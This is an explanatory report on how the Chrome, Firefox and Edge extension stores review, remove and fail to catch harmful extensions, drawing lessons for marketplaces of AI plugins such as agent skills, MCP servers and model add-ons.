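# Store review and forced removal as a model for AI plugin marketplaces: the lessons of browser extensions

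## Browser extensions, AI plugins and the stores that distribute them

A browser extension is a small third-party program that adds functions to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements, checking grammar or looking for discount codes. Most people get their extensions from a store run by the browser's maker. Google, Mozilla and Microsoft each run one. They check what developers submit, publish what passes and later remove some of it.

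AI companies now distribute third-party software in much the same way. An AI plugin is any third-party add-on that gives an AI model or agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) new instructions, tools or weights. Users choose plugins from a marketplace, which is any catalogue of add-ons to install, regardless of who runs it or how much they check. Browser extension stores have operated for longer, and researchers have studied how much harmful software gets past their checks.

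### What an extension contains

Take an imaginary extension called Home Currency, which converts the prices on shopping sites into the user's own currency. Its developer writes it in HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages of ordinary web pages, and packs the files into a single archive. Only one file must have a fixed name, according to Google's *Get started*: the manifest, `manifest.json`, which describes the extension to the browser. For Home Currency it might look like this:

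```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Home Currency",
  "version": "1.0",
  "permissions": ["storage"],
  "host_permissions": ["https://*/*"],
  "background": { "service_worker": "background.js" },
  "content_scripts": [
    { "matches": ["https://*/*"], "js": ["convert.js"] }
  ]
}
```

The `background` line points to the background script, which current Chrome extensions run as a "service worker". It holds the main logic and starts when something happens in the browser, such as a tab closing. The `content_scripts` lines name code that the browser inserts into web pages, in this case every page with an https address. A content script can read and change its page, which is how Home Currency finds a price and rewrites it. It has little access to the browser's own functions. But it can pass messages to the background script, which has that access, as *Two Heads are Better Than One*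 (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) explains. Together the two scripts can read a page and send its contents somewhere else. Firefox extensions have the same basic parts, which Mozilla's *Anatomy of an extension* describes.

Google also requires developers to put all of an extension's logic into the package, so Home Currency may not download more JavaScript once it is running. It may still fetch data, such as the day's exchange rates.

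### Permissions

A permission is an entry in the manifest that opens a browser function, or a set of websites, to the extension. The `storage` permission lets Home Currency remember which currency the user chose. The pattern `https://*/*` is a host permission that covers every site with an https address. According to Google's *Declare permissions*, host permissions, sometimes in combination with other entries, let an extension read cookies, monitor network requests and insert scripts into pages. An extension with broad host permissions can collect a user's browsing history, scrape data from banking sites or harvest passwords, according to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*.

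Chrome warns users about some permissions before installation. In Google's list, the `history` permission carries the warning "Read and change your browsing history on all signed-in devices", while `storage` and `alarms` carry none. An extension that asks for the `tabs` permission normally triggers a warning about browsing history, but according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, the warning for access to all addresses hides it if the extension asks for both. Developers can instead request a permission when the user needs it, or use `activeTab`, which gives temporary access to the site the user is on and triggers no warning.

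A permission doesn't reveal what an extension will do with its access. Home Currency has to read every shopping page to find the prices, and a program written to steal card numbers would need the same line in its manifest, so even a user who studies the warning carefully can't tell the two apart.

### Automatic updates

If an extension's developer is active, users are rarely still running the version they installed a year earlier. Chrome updates extensions without any action by the user. By default, it checks every installed extension for a new version at startup and then every few hours, according to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*. It installs a new version once the extension is idle, which mostly means the background script has stopped running and no page belonging to the extension is open. A very busy extension may not update until the browser restarts.

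The one important exception is that if a new version adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. This is a useful safeguard, but it depends on the manifest and ignores the rest of the code. Home Currency can already read every https page, so a new version that also copies those pages to a remote server needs no further permission, and Chrome would not disable it.

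Automatic updates also deliver security fixes, so switching them off would leave users with old flaws. Administrators of company computers can instead pin an extension to one version and move to the next when they choose.

### The three main stores

The Chrome Web Store is by far the largest of the three. According to Chaudhry and colleagues, it held nearly 200,000 active extensions in December 2025, compared with fewer than 57,000 in the Firefox store and under 28,000 in Microsoft's store for Edge. Some other browsers, such as Brave, have no store of their own and rely on Chrome's. Edge supports almost all the functions Chrome offers extensions, so developers can publish virtually the same package in both stores. ChromeStats, a service that archives the stores daily, has matched about 6,000 extensions across the two.

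The contents of the Chrome store turn over quickly. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, tracked it from July 2020 to February 2023 and found that on average 2,687 extensions arrived and 3,775 left each month. Only about 60% of the extensions added in 2021 were still there a year later. About 64% of extensions had fewer than 100 users, and 0.27% had more than a million. Reviewers therefore spend most of their time on extensions that hardly anybody will install, while a mistake about one of the few very popular ones affects a great many people.

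The review workload has grown since then. Google's *What's new in web extensions* (Mihajlija, 2026) reports that monthly registrations of new developers more than doubled in a year, and connects the rise with AI tools that make extensions easier to write. By August 2026, the volume of submissions had lengthened review times for many publishers. *Chrome Web Store updates* (Bay, 2026) announced Google's response, which included faster reviews and a new default limit of two published extensions per account. Publishers who already had more could keep them, and anyone can ask for a higher limit.

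### Four kinds of AI plugin

An **agent skill** is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to perform a task. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a skill for PDF files as its standard example. Its folder contains instructions in plain English, a guide to filling in forms and a small program that fills them in. At startup the agent loads only the skill's name and description. When the user asks for the text of a PDF, the agent opens the instructions and follows them. If the instructions call for the program, the agent runs it and sees its output but not its code.

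What a skill can access depends on where the agent runs. A skill run through Anthropic's API has no network access. In Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on the user's own machine, it has the same network access as any other program there. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a skill's scripts run in Claude Code with the full rights of a local program, although the product now also offers modes that restrict access to files and the network. Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025, and community marketplaces have since gathered hundreds of thousands of skills. The Chrome store took far longer to approach that number of extensions.

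An **MCP server** is a program, local or remote, that offers tools to an AI agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. The Filesystem server, for example, runs on the user's computer and lets the agent read, write and move files. The user chooses which folders it may access, but the server itself enforces that limit. The protocol's documentation warns that the server runs with the permissions of the user's account and can do anything with files that the user could do by hand. A dishonest server started the same way could therefore ignore the limit.

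An **assistant app** is a third-party service listed in a chat assistant's directory and used from inside the assistant. One example in ChatGPT is Canva, a design service. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that the app can draw on the conversation and on what ChatGPT remembers about the user, so someone who asks for a business flyer may get one that already features dog-walking. Other apps give ChatGPT access to a user's account. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), a user connects Google Drive by signing in with Google and agreeing to a stated scope, such as read access to files, and ChatGPT receives a token instead of the password. Users can then choose how often ChatGPT asks for approval, from every time to (for some apps) never, but this setting doesn't change what the app can access.

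A **model add-on** is a downloadable model file or adapter that changes or extends a model. People share these files through model hubs like Hugging Face. A typical example is a style adapter for an image generator, a small file of numbers that makes the model draw in a particular style. The numbers alone can only change what the model produces, so they can't open a folder or log in to an account. But some file formats, notably Python's pickle, can also carry program code, which runs with the user's permissions as soon as the file loads.

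A single package often combines these kinds. OpenAI uses "plugin" more narrowly, for a package that can hold skills, apps or both. Its *Plugins in ChatGPT* mentions packages with MCP apps that run on the user's computer. A package for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also include "hooks", scripts that run at fixed moments, such as before the agent uses a tool. A single catalogue entry may therefore reach both an online account and a local disk.

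### The life of a listed extension

Home Currency begins its life in the Chrome store when its developer uploads the package and submits it. Google then makes a listing-time review, the check on a submission before it first appears. Software handles part of this and people handle part, and the answer usually comes within a few days. Google has to decide whether to approve the extension or reject it. A rejected developer gets an email that names the broken policy, and can appeal. (For malware there is a harsher procedure, which may end with Google suspending the developer's account.)

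Home Currency passes review. Its page goes live immediately unless the developer chooses to delay it for up to 30 days. Google reviews this version again only if it has a reason to, or if the extension comes up for a periodic check.

A year later the extension has 40,000 users, and the developer submits version 1.4, which still converts prices but also sends the address of every page the user visits to a server abroad. Google reviews the update before releasing it. Google's *Update your Chrome Web Store item* describes this as "essentially the same review as new items receive". Users keep the old version unless Google approves the new one. If the reviewer misses the new code, Chrome delivers version 1.4 to the 40,000 users over the following hours and days. Because the extension has that many users, the developer could instead release the update to a small percentage of them first and widen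 the release later without another review.

Eventually someone notices the traffic and reports the extension. Google decides whether the report justifies a re-review (a fresh check of a published item) and, if so, how serious the problem is. It may find nothing and take no action. For a minor violation, it warns the developer and typically allows 7 to 30 days for a fix. During that time the page stays up, new users can still install the extension, and existing users get no notice. For a more serious violation, Google takes the extension down immediately.

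Delisting Home Currency removes it from the catalogue but does not by itself remove installed copies. Google also has to decide whether the extension may come back. Delisted extensions usually can, once the developer submits a corrected version that passes review. Chaudhry and colleagues found no published reason for 72% of some 216,000 extensions that had left the Chrome store, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google or their developers removed them. The Edge and Firefox stores publish no reasons at all.

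The last decision, what to do about the 40,000 copies still running, depends on how Google classified the violation. If it was an ordinary policy breach, Chrome disables the copies after several weeks without a fix, and users can turn them back on; if it was malware, Chrome disables every copy and users cannot re-enable it. Both are forced disabling, but an ordinary breach gives the operator of that server abroad much more time.

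Home Currency did only what its description promised when Google reviewed it for listing, so even a perfect reviewer would have approved it, as Google did. A marketplace that puts most of its effort into that review can miss changes in a product's behavior after it is listed.

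## What a store checks before it lists an extension

Before listing an extension, a store judges one package at one moment. When Home Currency was submitted to the Chrome store, the reviewer had its manifest, scripts, listing text and privacy statements, and had to decide whether that version broke Google's rules. The reviewer could not see the developer's plans for the following year or the replies the developer's server would send once the extension had users.

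Google and Mozilla both ban downloaded code, so the reviewer has the whole program. But a developer can write code that does nothing until a certain date, or until a server sends a certain value, and a reviewer who only runs the extension will see nothing wrong. To catch such code, a person or program has to read it and work out what it would do, so the stores care a great deal about whether code is readable.

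### Google's review

The first tests now happen before submission. As soon as a developer uploads a package to a draft, Google automatically checks that it installs on every platform Chrome supports, according to Bay. If it fails, the developer can fix it without first waiting in the review queue.

Google gives few details about the software and people that review submitted packages, partly to avoid helping attackers. In the discussion under Benz's *PSA* (2026), a notice about slow reviews, developers asked to see their place in the queue. Oliver Dunk, who works with extension developers at Google, replied that even this could tell bad actors how long Google looks at an item and how the system works.

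Every submission goes through the same review system, however long the developer has been in the store and however many users the extension has. But Google says reviewers look more closely at new developers, new extensions, requests for dangerous permissions and significant code changes. If Home Currency was its developer's first extension, it met the first three conditions when it was submitted.

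Permissions take time to review because Google has to verify that the extension needs each one and uses it properly. Home Currency's `storage` permission is easy to check, since the reviewer only has to find where the extension saves the user's currency. The pattern `https://*/*` is harder to check because the reviewer has to follow the text of a web page from the content script to the background script, and from there to any outside server, to make sure that the extension isn't sending more than it needs to. The reviewer also has to read some permissions together, because the access that `cookies` and `webRequest` give depends on which sites the extension can reach. The `tabs` and `downloads` permissions give access on their own.

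Review takes longer when an extension has a lot of code or its code is hard to read. Google bans obfuscation, which means rewriting code so that people can't follow it. It allows minification, which removes spaces and shortens names to make files smaller. Google acknowledges that minification can make review harder, and asks developers to submit the code as they wrote it where possible. Reviewers may therefore still have to read thousands of lines of code with one-letter variable names.

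Google rejects submissions for many reasons besides malice, so the number of rejections is a poor measure of the number of attacks. Benz says broken links to a privacy policy are a common reason, and Google can also reject a submission for unused code that violates a policy.

### Mozilla's review

Until 2017, a person reviewed every add-on before Mozilla released it in the Firefox store. This caution made sense because add-ons could take nearly full control of the browser and sometimes of the computer, but developers waited weeks or even months for an answer. Mozilla's *Openness and security* (2020) describes how a new extension system limited the damage an add-on could do, and how Mozilla switched to automated checks, with human review for submissions that looked risky. After that, most extensions appeared within hours, and a person might look at them later or not at all.

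Mozilla made this change because it didn't have enough reviewers. In 2020 it still called human review the most reliable way to verify an add-on, because JavaScript is complex and its meaning depends heavily on context. But developers were submitting more than 20,000 new versions a month, and Mozilla could promise human review of every version only for the hundred or so extensions in its Recommended program. It put a warning on the pages of all the others. Mozilla has since told developers that a person must also review each submission of an extension with a very large number of users before it is approved.

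Mozilla checks Firefox extensions even when developers distribute them from their own websites instead of its store. Ordinary release and beta versions of Firefox install only extensions that Mozilla has signed, and according to Mozilla's *Signing and distributing your add-on*, every add-on goes through automated validation before signing. Validation can take up to 24 hours, or longer if Mozilla selects the submission for manual review.

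When a person reviews an extension, the review is quite thorough. Mozilla's *Add-on Policies*, as of mid-2026, call for a code review and a basic test of the extension's functions. If the extension needs an account, the developer must give the reviewer a login. A developer who submits minified or machine-generated code must also send the original source and build instructions. The reviewers then build the package themselves, by default on a standard Ubuntu system whose exact software versions are listed in Mozilla's *Source code submission*. If their result differs from the submitted package, Mozilla may reject it. Without this check, a developer could show the reviewer harmless source code and publish a package built from different code.

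### Microsoft's review

An extension either passes or fails Microsoft's review, and each update starts a new review, according to Microsoft's documentation for extension developers. When a company enrols, Microsoft also verifies details such as its name, address and main contact, usually within three to five business days. This makes it harder to publish under an invented company, but a real company can still publish a harmful extension.

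In 2022 Microsoft was still checking every submission by hand for malicious content. When a developer asked on its forum why an update had been waiting for a week (Importify, *Edge Extension update*, 2022), Josh Bodner, then a Microsoft employee, replied that the official target was seven business days but that reviews often took longer because of these manual checks.

Microsoft (2025) has since announced measures to shorten reviews, including a priority queue for selected extensions. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft expedites the Edge add-ons review process*, Microsoft selects these extensions automatically, using criteria such as how many people use the extension and whether its earlier submissions all passed. Google, by contrast, sends everybody through the same system. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) said it had automated many repeatable checks so that reviewers could spend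 more time on complex cases. It said that this had not lowered its standards or reduced the number of checks.

All three stores therefore combine software with human judgement. They differ mainly in when a person gets involved and how much that person can find out about the code.

### WebEval

The best figures in favor of store review come from Google and are more than ten years old. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) describes WebEval, the system Google built to find malicious extensions in the Chrome store. WebEval ran extensions in a test environment, analyzed their code and considered their developers' records, and human experts worked alongside it. Its measured detection rate was 96.5%.

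Over three years Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of everything developers submitted, and removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. Without store review, roughly one new extension in ten would have been an attack on its users.

In the same study, fewer than 100 malicious extensions escaped immediate detection, but they infected over 50 million Chrome users, an average of more than half a million each. A store can therefore catch nearly all malicious extensions and still fail many users if the ones it misses become popular.

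The true detection rate may have been lower than 96.5%, because Google could not count malware that nobody had identified. Jagpal and colleagues also found that attackers made money mainly from web traffic and tracking users, and much less from email spam or bank theft. That matters for review because many honest extensions also read pages and contact servers, so there may be no single line of code that reveals the attacker.

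The figures describe the Chrome store from about 2012 to 2015, and both extensions and attackers have changed since. They are still a realistic starting point for considering what a good detection rate can achieve.

### False alarms and repeated attempts

A hypothetical store receives 10,000 submissions, 10% of them malicious. Its review catches 96.5% of the malicious ones, as WebEval did, and wrongly rejects 1% of the benign ones. The 1% is an assumption, and a somewhat optimistic one, because *It's not Easy* (2025) tested machine-learning detectors on a large collection of Chrome extensions and measured 98% accuracy with fewer than 2% false positives.

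The table shows the result, together with a second case in which only 1% of submissions are malicious.

| Of 10,000 submissions | 10% malicious | 1% malicious |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malicious submissions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Malicious and rejected | 965 | 96.5 |
| Malicious and approved | 35 | 3.5 |
| Honest submissions | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Honest and rejected | 90 | 99 |
| Share of rejections that are right | about 91% | about 49% |

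The last row follows from a short formula. If *p* is the malicious share of submissions, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of rejections that are right} = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

In the first case, the share of rejections that are correct is 0.0965 / (0.0965 + 0.009), or about 0.91. In the second, *p* is ten times smaller and the share drops to about one half, although the review is just as accurate. Honest submissions are so numerous that a 1% error rate produces about as many mistaken rejections as correct ones. A store in this position can't treat a rejection as proof of bad intent, and it needs an appeal process that works.

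The 35 malicious extensions that pass are a problem of a different kind, because attackers can try again. Suppose an attacker makes 20 attempts, each with a 3.5% chance of getting through, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.965^{20} \approx 0.51$$

So a review that stops any single attempt 96.5% of the time stops this attacker slightly less than half the time.

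Real attempts are not independent, so the true probability could be higher or lower than 51%. An attacker who resubmits the same file will probably fail again if the store has a record of it, but one who changes the file after each rejection may learn what the reviewers look for and do better with each attempt. Google tries to make that learning harder by withholding the details when it finds malware.

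*Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) compared extensions in the Chrome store and found that 86% of those that broke the rules, not all of them malware, were identical or extremely similar to items Google had already vetted. A store with good records of what it had already dealt with should easily recognize a near-identical copy, so attackers probably gained more from repetition than they should have.

### The surge of 2026

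The arithmetic above assumes that the quality of review stays the same however many submissions arrive. In 2026 the stores had trouble keeping up. Mozilla's *Important update*, a notice to developers from that year, reported up to four times as many new add-ons and versions as before. The new versions also had more files and more lines of code. Mozilla said that more people with little coding skill were writing add-ons, and that malicious attacks had become more regular than ever.

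Mozilla's capacity to review had not changed much. Only a small percentage of daily submissions go into the manual queue, but a Mozilla employee estimated that those wait three days to three weeks, and in some cases up to five weeks.

A surge like this can make a larger share of rejections wrong even if reviewers are as accurate as before. In the hypothetical store with 1,000 malicious submissions out of 10,000, suppose 30,000 more submissions arrive, all honest. The store now wrongly rejects 390 honest extensions instead of 90, and the share of its rejections that are right falls from about 91% to 71%. Mozilla's account shows that some of the additional submissions in the actual surge were malicious, so the share may have fallen less, but the number of honest developers wrongly rejected would still rise.

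Google announced its own delays on April 23, 2026. Benz advised developers to submit early, ask for fewer permissions and leave pending items alone, since canceling and resubmitting would send them to the back of the queue. Several developers objected that nobody can schedule a bug fix in advance. One, whose extension was getting over 200,000 installs a month, expected to wait 28 days to repair a fault that affected every new user.

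Many developers asked Google to review established extensions before new ones, or to sell faster reviews. Dunk answered that Google had no process for expediting a review on request, and that holding back new extensions would not solve the problem because submissions of all kinds had risen. Developers could return to the previous version if it still worked. This did not help Inssist, an Instagram tool with 600,000 users, because a change in the browser itself had stopped it from working properly.

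Google's explanations of the queue were not entirely consistent. On April 29, Benz wrote that the team had found ways to better prioritize extensions. A week later, Dunk told another developer that there was no prioritization system and that some submissions needed a deeper review. By August, Google said it had improved its "prioritization framework" and that review times were back to normal.

The limit of two extensions per account, also announced in August, is only the initial limit. Google sets each publisher's limit individually, based on factors such as the quality and usage of their published extensions, and answers most requests for a higher limit immediately.

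The limit makes it harder to fill the store with near-identical copies from a single account. It does much less to stop someone who opens several accounts. Google has also not always dealt with the accounts it already knew. *Did I Vet You Before?* found that 11% of the rule-breaking extensions still in the store at the end of its data collection came from publishers whose earlier items Google had vetted.

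Stores can also make it harder to open new accounts. A Mozilla employee said that Chrome requires developers to have an active credit card before they submit an extension, and that Mozilla would not do the same because it wants to keep the web open and inclusive. Mozilla's position is reasonable, since a card requirement would also exclude some honest developers, but it leaves Mozilla with one less way to deter repeat attackers.

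### Wrongful and unexplained rejections

Google kept Inssist's fix in its review queue for two weeks, then rejected it under the code "Red Potassium". (Google labels types of violation with a color and a chemical element.) According to the developer, the reviewer misquoted the extension's short description by adding the word "free", then objected that the product was not free. The description hadn't changed since the previous version.

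Another developer pointed out that the longer text on Inssist's store page did contain the word "free". Inssist replied that the rejection had cited the short description, and that the function in question was free anyway. It removed the word everywhere and resubmitted the extension for review. Inssist estimated its loss at 12% of subscription revenue, not counting refunds and support costs. Nobody from Google responded to this complaint in the discussion, so only Inssist's account is public, but it shows how a small disagreement about wording can become expensive when each attempt takes weeks.

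Developers have had similar trouble with Mozilla. In February 2026, Harmonic Security sent Mozilla the requested source code 73 hours before the deadline. The system still rejected the version automatically when the deadline passed, the company reported in *Awaiting review. 7 days until disabling of signed released versions* (2026). A Mozilla employee offered to help make the company's older versions compliant. The timer that triggered the rejection was apparently not connected to the queue for human code review.

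Another company, Pieces, complained in the discussion of Mozilla's *Add-ons Policies Changes* (2025) that Mozilla had begun to flag its code as obfuscated. Reviewers then asked for all of its source code and related dependencies, which the company considered a risk to its security and confidentiality. Mozilla promises in its policies that an administrator reviews the source and that Mozilla does not redistribute it. This may not satisfy companies that regard their code as a trade secret, but reviewers can't tell much about code they can't read, and there is no obvious way to meet both needs.

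Rejections can also seem unexplained because stores use standard texts. Mozilla's *Add-ons/Reviewers/Guide/Review Decision* tells reviewers to choose a prepared response whenever one fits and to write their own only when none does, so that developers get consistent answers they can act on. An email with the name of a policy gives little help to a developer who believes that a reviewer at Google misread a sentence. Microsoft lets developers download a certification report after the review.

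These few complaints come from people who were losing money or time, and they can't be used to estimate how often stores make mistakes. They do show that a false alarm harms a developer more when the review queue is long. It also harms users, because the rejected version may fix a bug.

### Featured badges

Stores also recommend some of the extensions they list. Google gave a "Featured" badge to extensions it considered high quality, and many developers thought they needed one to attract users. In August 2026 Google stopped accepting nominations and announced that it would end the badge later in the year. It argued that standards for all extensions had risen, especially in security and performance, so users no longer learned much from the badge. It now wants users to rely on ratings, which will give more weight to recent reviews.

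In September 2026, Microsoft began updating its Featured badges for extensions every 15 days, using more than 60 signals and a largely automated evaluation. Developers can't apply for the badge or appeal its removal. Microsoft's documentation states that the badge is "not a judgment of safety", but users who hover over it read that the extension "has been verified", and many will take that to mean the extension is safe.

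Malwarebytes' *“Sleeper” browser extensions woke up as spyware on 4 million devices* reports on five extensions that had behaved well for years, built up millions of installs and in some cases earned Featured or Verified status in the Chrome and Edge stores. In mid-2024 their developers released updates that turned them into spyware. The extensions with Featured or Verified status may well have deserved it when the stores awarded it.

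## How long harmful extensions stay listed

A harmful extension that passes review can stay in a store for years. How badly the store performed in such a case depends on who flagged the extension and when. Reports often say that a store left up a "flagged" extension, which suggests that someone ignored a warning, but the flag could have come from a Reddit user, a security company or the store itself.

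Suppose Google approves Home Currency 1.4, the version that reports every page its users visit, on March 1. A researcher tells Google about the tracking on June 1, and Google removes the extension on June 15. The harmful version was in the store for 106 days, but Google didn't know about the tracking for the first 92, so only the last 14 count as a delay in acting on a report. The developer may then submit a clean version, get the extension listed again and later put the tracking back, in which case the store is offering an extension it has already judged harmful.

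Outsiders can usually see when a harmful version of an extension appeared and when the extension left the store. They rarely know when Google first heard about the problem, so most published figures combine the time before Google heard with the time it then took to remove the extension.

### Before the store finds out

The best-known figures come from Hsu and colleagues, who collected records of extensions that Google removed from the Chrome store between July 2020 and May 2023. Google removed 10,426 of them for malware and 15,404 for policy violations. The malware extensions had stayed listed for an average of 380 days. One of them, TeleApp, stayed listed for 3,105 days, or eight and a half years. One of the policy violators, No More Holidays, had gone almost eleven years without an update when Google found the violation.

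Hsu and colleagues counted the days from an extension's last update to its removal for malware, so their figures cover the time before Google decided that the extension contained malware. TeleApp's developer last updated it in December 2013, and Google found the malware in June 2022. Someone may have reported it earlier, but the data can't show that. The 380-day average is good evidence that Google was slow to find malware, but it isn't evidence that Google knew about the malware and did nothing.

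The true delay may be longer, as Hsu and colleagues point out, because an extension could have been malicious before its last update. In some cases it may also be shorter. Google used to let extensions download code after installation, so one last updated in 2013 could have turned harmful years later. The store's rules have also changed. According to *Did I Vet You Before?*, Google banned sets of highly similar extensions in June 2021 and gave wallpaper extensions as an example. A wallpaper extension from 2019 may have complied with the rules for its first two years, but the study of removals counts that time as part of the delay.

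A few developers also have a large influence on the average. Google removed 1,041 extensions by a single developer, newtabexperience.com, for malware. That is a tenth of the malware sample. Many of them were the same program with different wallpaper, and Google removed nearly all of one such group within five days in October 2020. (In May 2023 the developer still had 434 other extensions in the store.)

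Attackers work hard to avoid detection. In June 2026 Microsoft removed 119 malicious extensions from the Edge store that had posed as ad blockers, VPNs and translators. SC Media's *Microsoft dismantles StegoAd campaign using malicious Edge extensions* (2026) describes how the extensions hid JavaScript in image and font files and did nothing for days after installation. They waited longer if someone opened the browser's developer tools, as a reviewer might well do. The attackers' server also checked each browser before sending any harmful code. SC Media reports about 2.6 million installs over two years, while Hale (2026), in *Microsoft takes down over 100 malicious Edge extensions*, gives the same total for the period since 2021.

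A campaign called GhostPoster used a similar trick in all three main stores. LayerX's *Browser Extensions Gone Rogue* reports 840,000 installs and traces the campaign back to 2020. TechRadar's *More malicious browser extensions uncovered* says some of the extensions first appeared that year and concludes that people had been exposed to malware for years. That is likely for the campaign as a whole, but we can't tell from a single extension's upload date when the harmful code was added.

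### Users and ratings

Hsu and colleagues also estimated that more than 346 million users had installed a malicious, rule-breaking or vulnerable extension in about three years. Malware accounted for 280 million of these. The total is the sum of each extension's user count when it left the store, or in May 2023 if it was still listed. Google's user count covers only browsers that contacted its update servers in the previous week, so it leaves out people who had already uninstalled the extension. But the total counts someone with three bad extensions three times. It therefore measures installations, and the number of different people who installed these extensions is unknown.

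Most harmful extensions had few users, but a small number had very many. The median extension with a policy violation had 18 users, while Casino Volcano had 8.58 million, nearly 14% of all users in that group. Malicious extensions were more popular than benign ones. A quarter of malicious extensions had over 5,000 users, while a quarter of benign extensions had over 220.

These users could not have recognized the malware from its ratings. Among extensions that had ratings, the median score was 4.997 out of 5 for malware and 5 for benign extensions. About half of the malicious extensions had no rating at all, which led Hsu and colleagues to doubt that fake reviews were widespread. The high scores more likely reflect the features users can see, such as price conversion or ad blocking, which can work well while the extension steals data. Google's plan to give recent reviews more weight may help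 when an extension visibly gets worse, but it can't help with harm that users don't notice.

### Known flaws that stay listed

The strongest evidence that stores leave known problems in place comes from extensions with security flaws. Their developers usually mean no harm, but a malicious website may be able to exploit a mistake in the code to steal data from the extension's users. Hsu and colleagues followed 184 Chrome extensions in which other researchers had found such flaws by March 2021. In February 2023, 116 were still in the store. Developers had updated 38 of these at least once and left the other 78 unchanged.

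An extension that nobody has updated still has its flaw, so at least 42% of the original group were still listed and vulnerable two years after the researchers disclosed the problem. The study's abstract rounds this to half. The true share could be as high as 63%, because an update doesn't necessarily fix the flaw. The 78 extensions had over 450,000 active users between them. The share was even higher in an earlier follow-up, where 160 of 193 vulnerable extensions found in 2020 were still listed and vulnerable a year later.

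Vulnerable versions of extensions stayed in the store for an average of 1,248 days, compared with 1,152 for benign extensions, so a known flaw doesn't seem to have shortened an extension's time there.

A store has some good reasons to treat flaws differently from malware. An attacker may never exploit a flaw, and removing the extension takes a useful tool away from its users. But waiting for the developer to fix the flaw works badly when the developer may no longer be active. Almost 60% of the extensions in the Chrome store in February 2023 had never received an update. Hsu and colleagues recommend at least telling the affected users, which seems sensible.

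Stores act on some outside reports. According to *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader* (Fadilpašić, 2026), Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, which had 1.6 million installs, in July 2026 after researchers found that it could collect users' data. For *Did I Vet You Before?*, researchers sent Google 180 extensions that they had checked by hand and found to break the rules. These included 23 empty extensions from Google's own corporate accounts, and all 23 disappeared shortly afterwards. The researchers received no official response, and their paper gives no outcome for the other 157.

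### Copies of removed extensions

*Did I Vet You Before?* tested how well Google recognizes copies of extensions it has already removed. The researchers crawled the Chrome store daily from March 2020 to March 2024 and collected 366,617 extensions. They also recorded the labels Google gives the extensions it removes: malware, policy violation or minor policy violation.

For each extension, the researchers listed the entries in its manifest and the browser functions its code used. A language model turned each list into a set of numbers, with similar lists getting similar numbers, and an algorithm used these to group similar extensions into clusters. If Google had taken down at least one extension in a cluster, the researchers counted the others as probably infringing too.

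The study grouped about 101,000 extensions into 6,444 clusters. Google had taken down 72% of the extensions and developers had withdrawn 11%. The remaining 17%, or 17,021 extensions, were still in the store. The study's figure of 86% near-copies comes from the same clusters. In each one, the researchers took the earliest extension that Google had removed and counted the similar ones published later.

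The 17,021 is probably too high. When the researchers tested their method on 220 pairs of extensions, it judged 83% of them correctly. A bigger problem is the assumption that one removal makes a whole cluster suspect. In the 65 largest clusters, about 2,400 extensions were still listed. Roughly 1,500 of these belonged to four groups that the researchers themselves found hard to classify as infringing:

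- apps for public display screens, made with Google's own tool
- older Chrome apps, some of them just shortcuts to a website
- Android apps repackaged for Chromebooks
- joke extensions that replace one word with another on every page.

Extensions that put a new picture on each new tab also account for much of the 86%. They made up 83% of the 65 largest clusters, and Google had removed nearly all of them by the end of the study.

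Hsu and colleagues compared the extensions' code and found nine screenshot extensions with different names and designs but exactly the same background script. Google removed one of them for a policy violation on January 20, 2023, another on February 11 and another on March 17. None of the three had changed in the meantime. Hsu and colleagues concluded that Google was not using code similarity in its reviews. That is a reasonable inference, although a policy violation can also be in the privacy policy or on the store page, where the nine may have differed.

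Similar code doesn't prove that an extension is harmful. In the largest cluster that Hsu and colleagues found, 1,397 extensions shared a short script that their developers had probably copied from a tutorial or a forum. The extension G-Eye had the same code as a malicious one but lacked the permissions to run the harmful part. A match should therefore prompt a re-review rather than automatic removal. Even so, a simple comparison would have flagged the other eight screenshot tools for review in January.

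Antivirus companies were not much help with this malware. *Did I Vet You Before?* searched VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, for 5,647 extensions that Google had labeled as malware. At least one engine recognized 83 of them, about 1%. But nobody had uploaded 95% of the extensions to VirusTotal. Of the roughly 270 that were there, the engines recognized about three in ten. That is still poor, but the main problem seems to be that Google removes malware without sharing it.

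Google's labels are not always reliable either. In one cluster of about 2,500 nearly identical wallpaper extensions, Google had labeled 822 as malware, 829 as policy violations and 899 as minor policy violations. The researchers also read the code of 90 popular extensions that Google had labeled as malware but VirusTotal had not. For 29 of them, they found no clear reason for the label. Others were clearly malware, including 12 that downloaded a disguised script that checked the user's country and, if it was the United States, sent off the address of every page the user visited.

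An extension can also return under its own name. Google removed AI Sidebar with DeepSeek AI in January 2026 for stealing users' conversations with AI models. Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026) reports that the developer then released a harmless version and admitted what the extension had done. Two weeks later, the developer released another update, which opened an advertising link every time the extension updated and when the user removed it. Google had good reason to check this developer's updates closely, but it let this one through. The extension was back in the Chrome store in August 2026, and Netskope saw hundreds of users a day getting the new malicious version, mainly because Google had listed it again.

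### Why the averages are so long

*Did I Vet You Before?* also measured how long infringing extensions stayed listed, counting from the release of the removed version. The median was 282 days for malware, 743 for policy violations and 443 for minor violations. Of all the extensions Google took down, it removed only 13% within a month and 4% within a week.

These numbers look hard to square with the 25 minutes in which Google removed half of all malicious extensions in the WebEval study. One possible explanation is that a few extreme cases distort the average. Suppose that out of 100 bad extensions, 90 last one day and 10 last 1,000 days. The median is one day, but the mean is

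$$\frac{90 \times 1 + 10 \times 1000}{100} = 100.9 \text{ days}$$

A reporter could then write that bad extensions stay listed for over three months, even though the store removes nine out of ten within a day. The actual median for malware, however, is 282 days, whereas in this example it would be close to one day.

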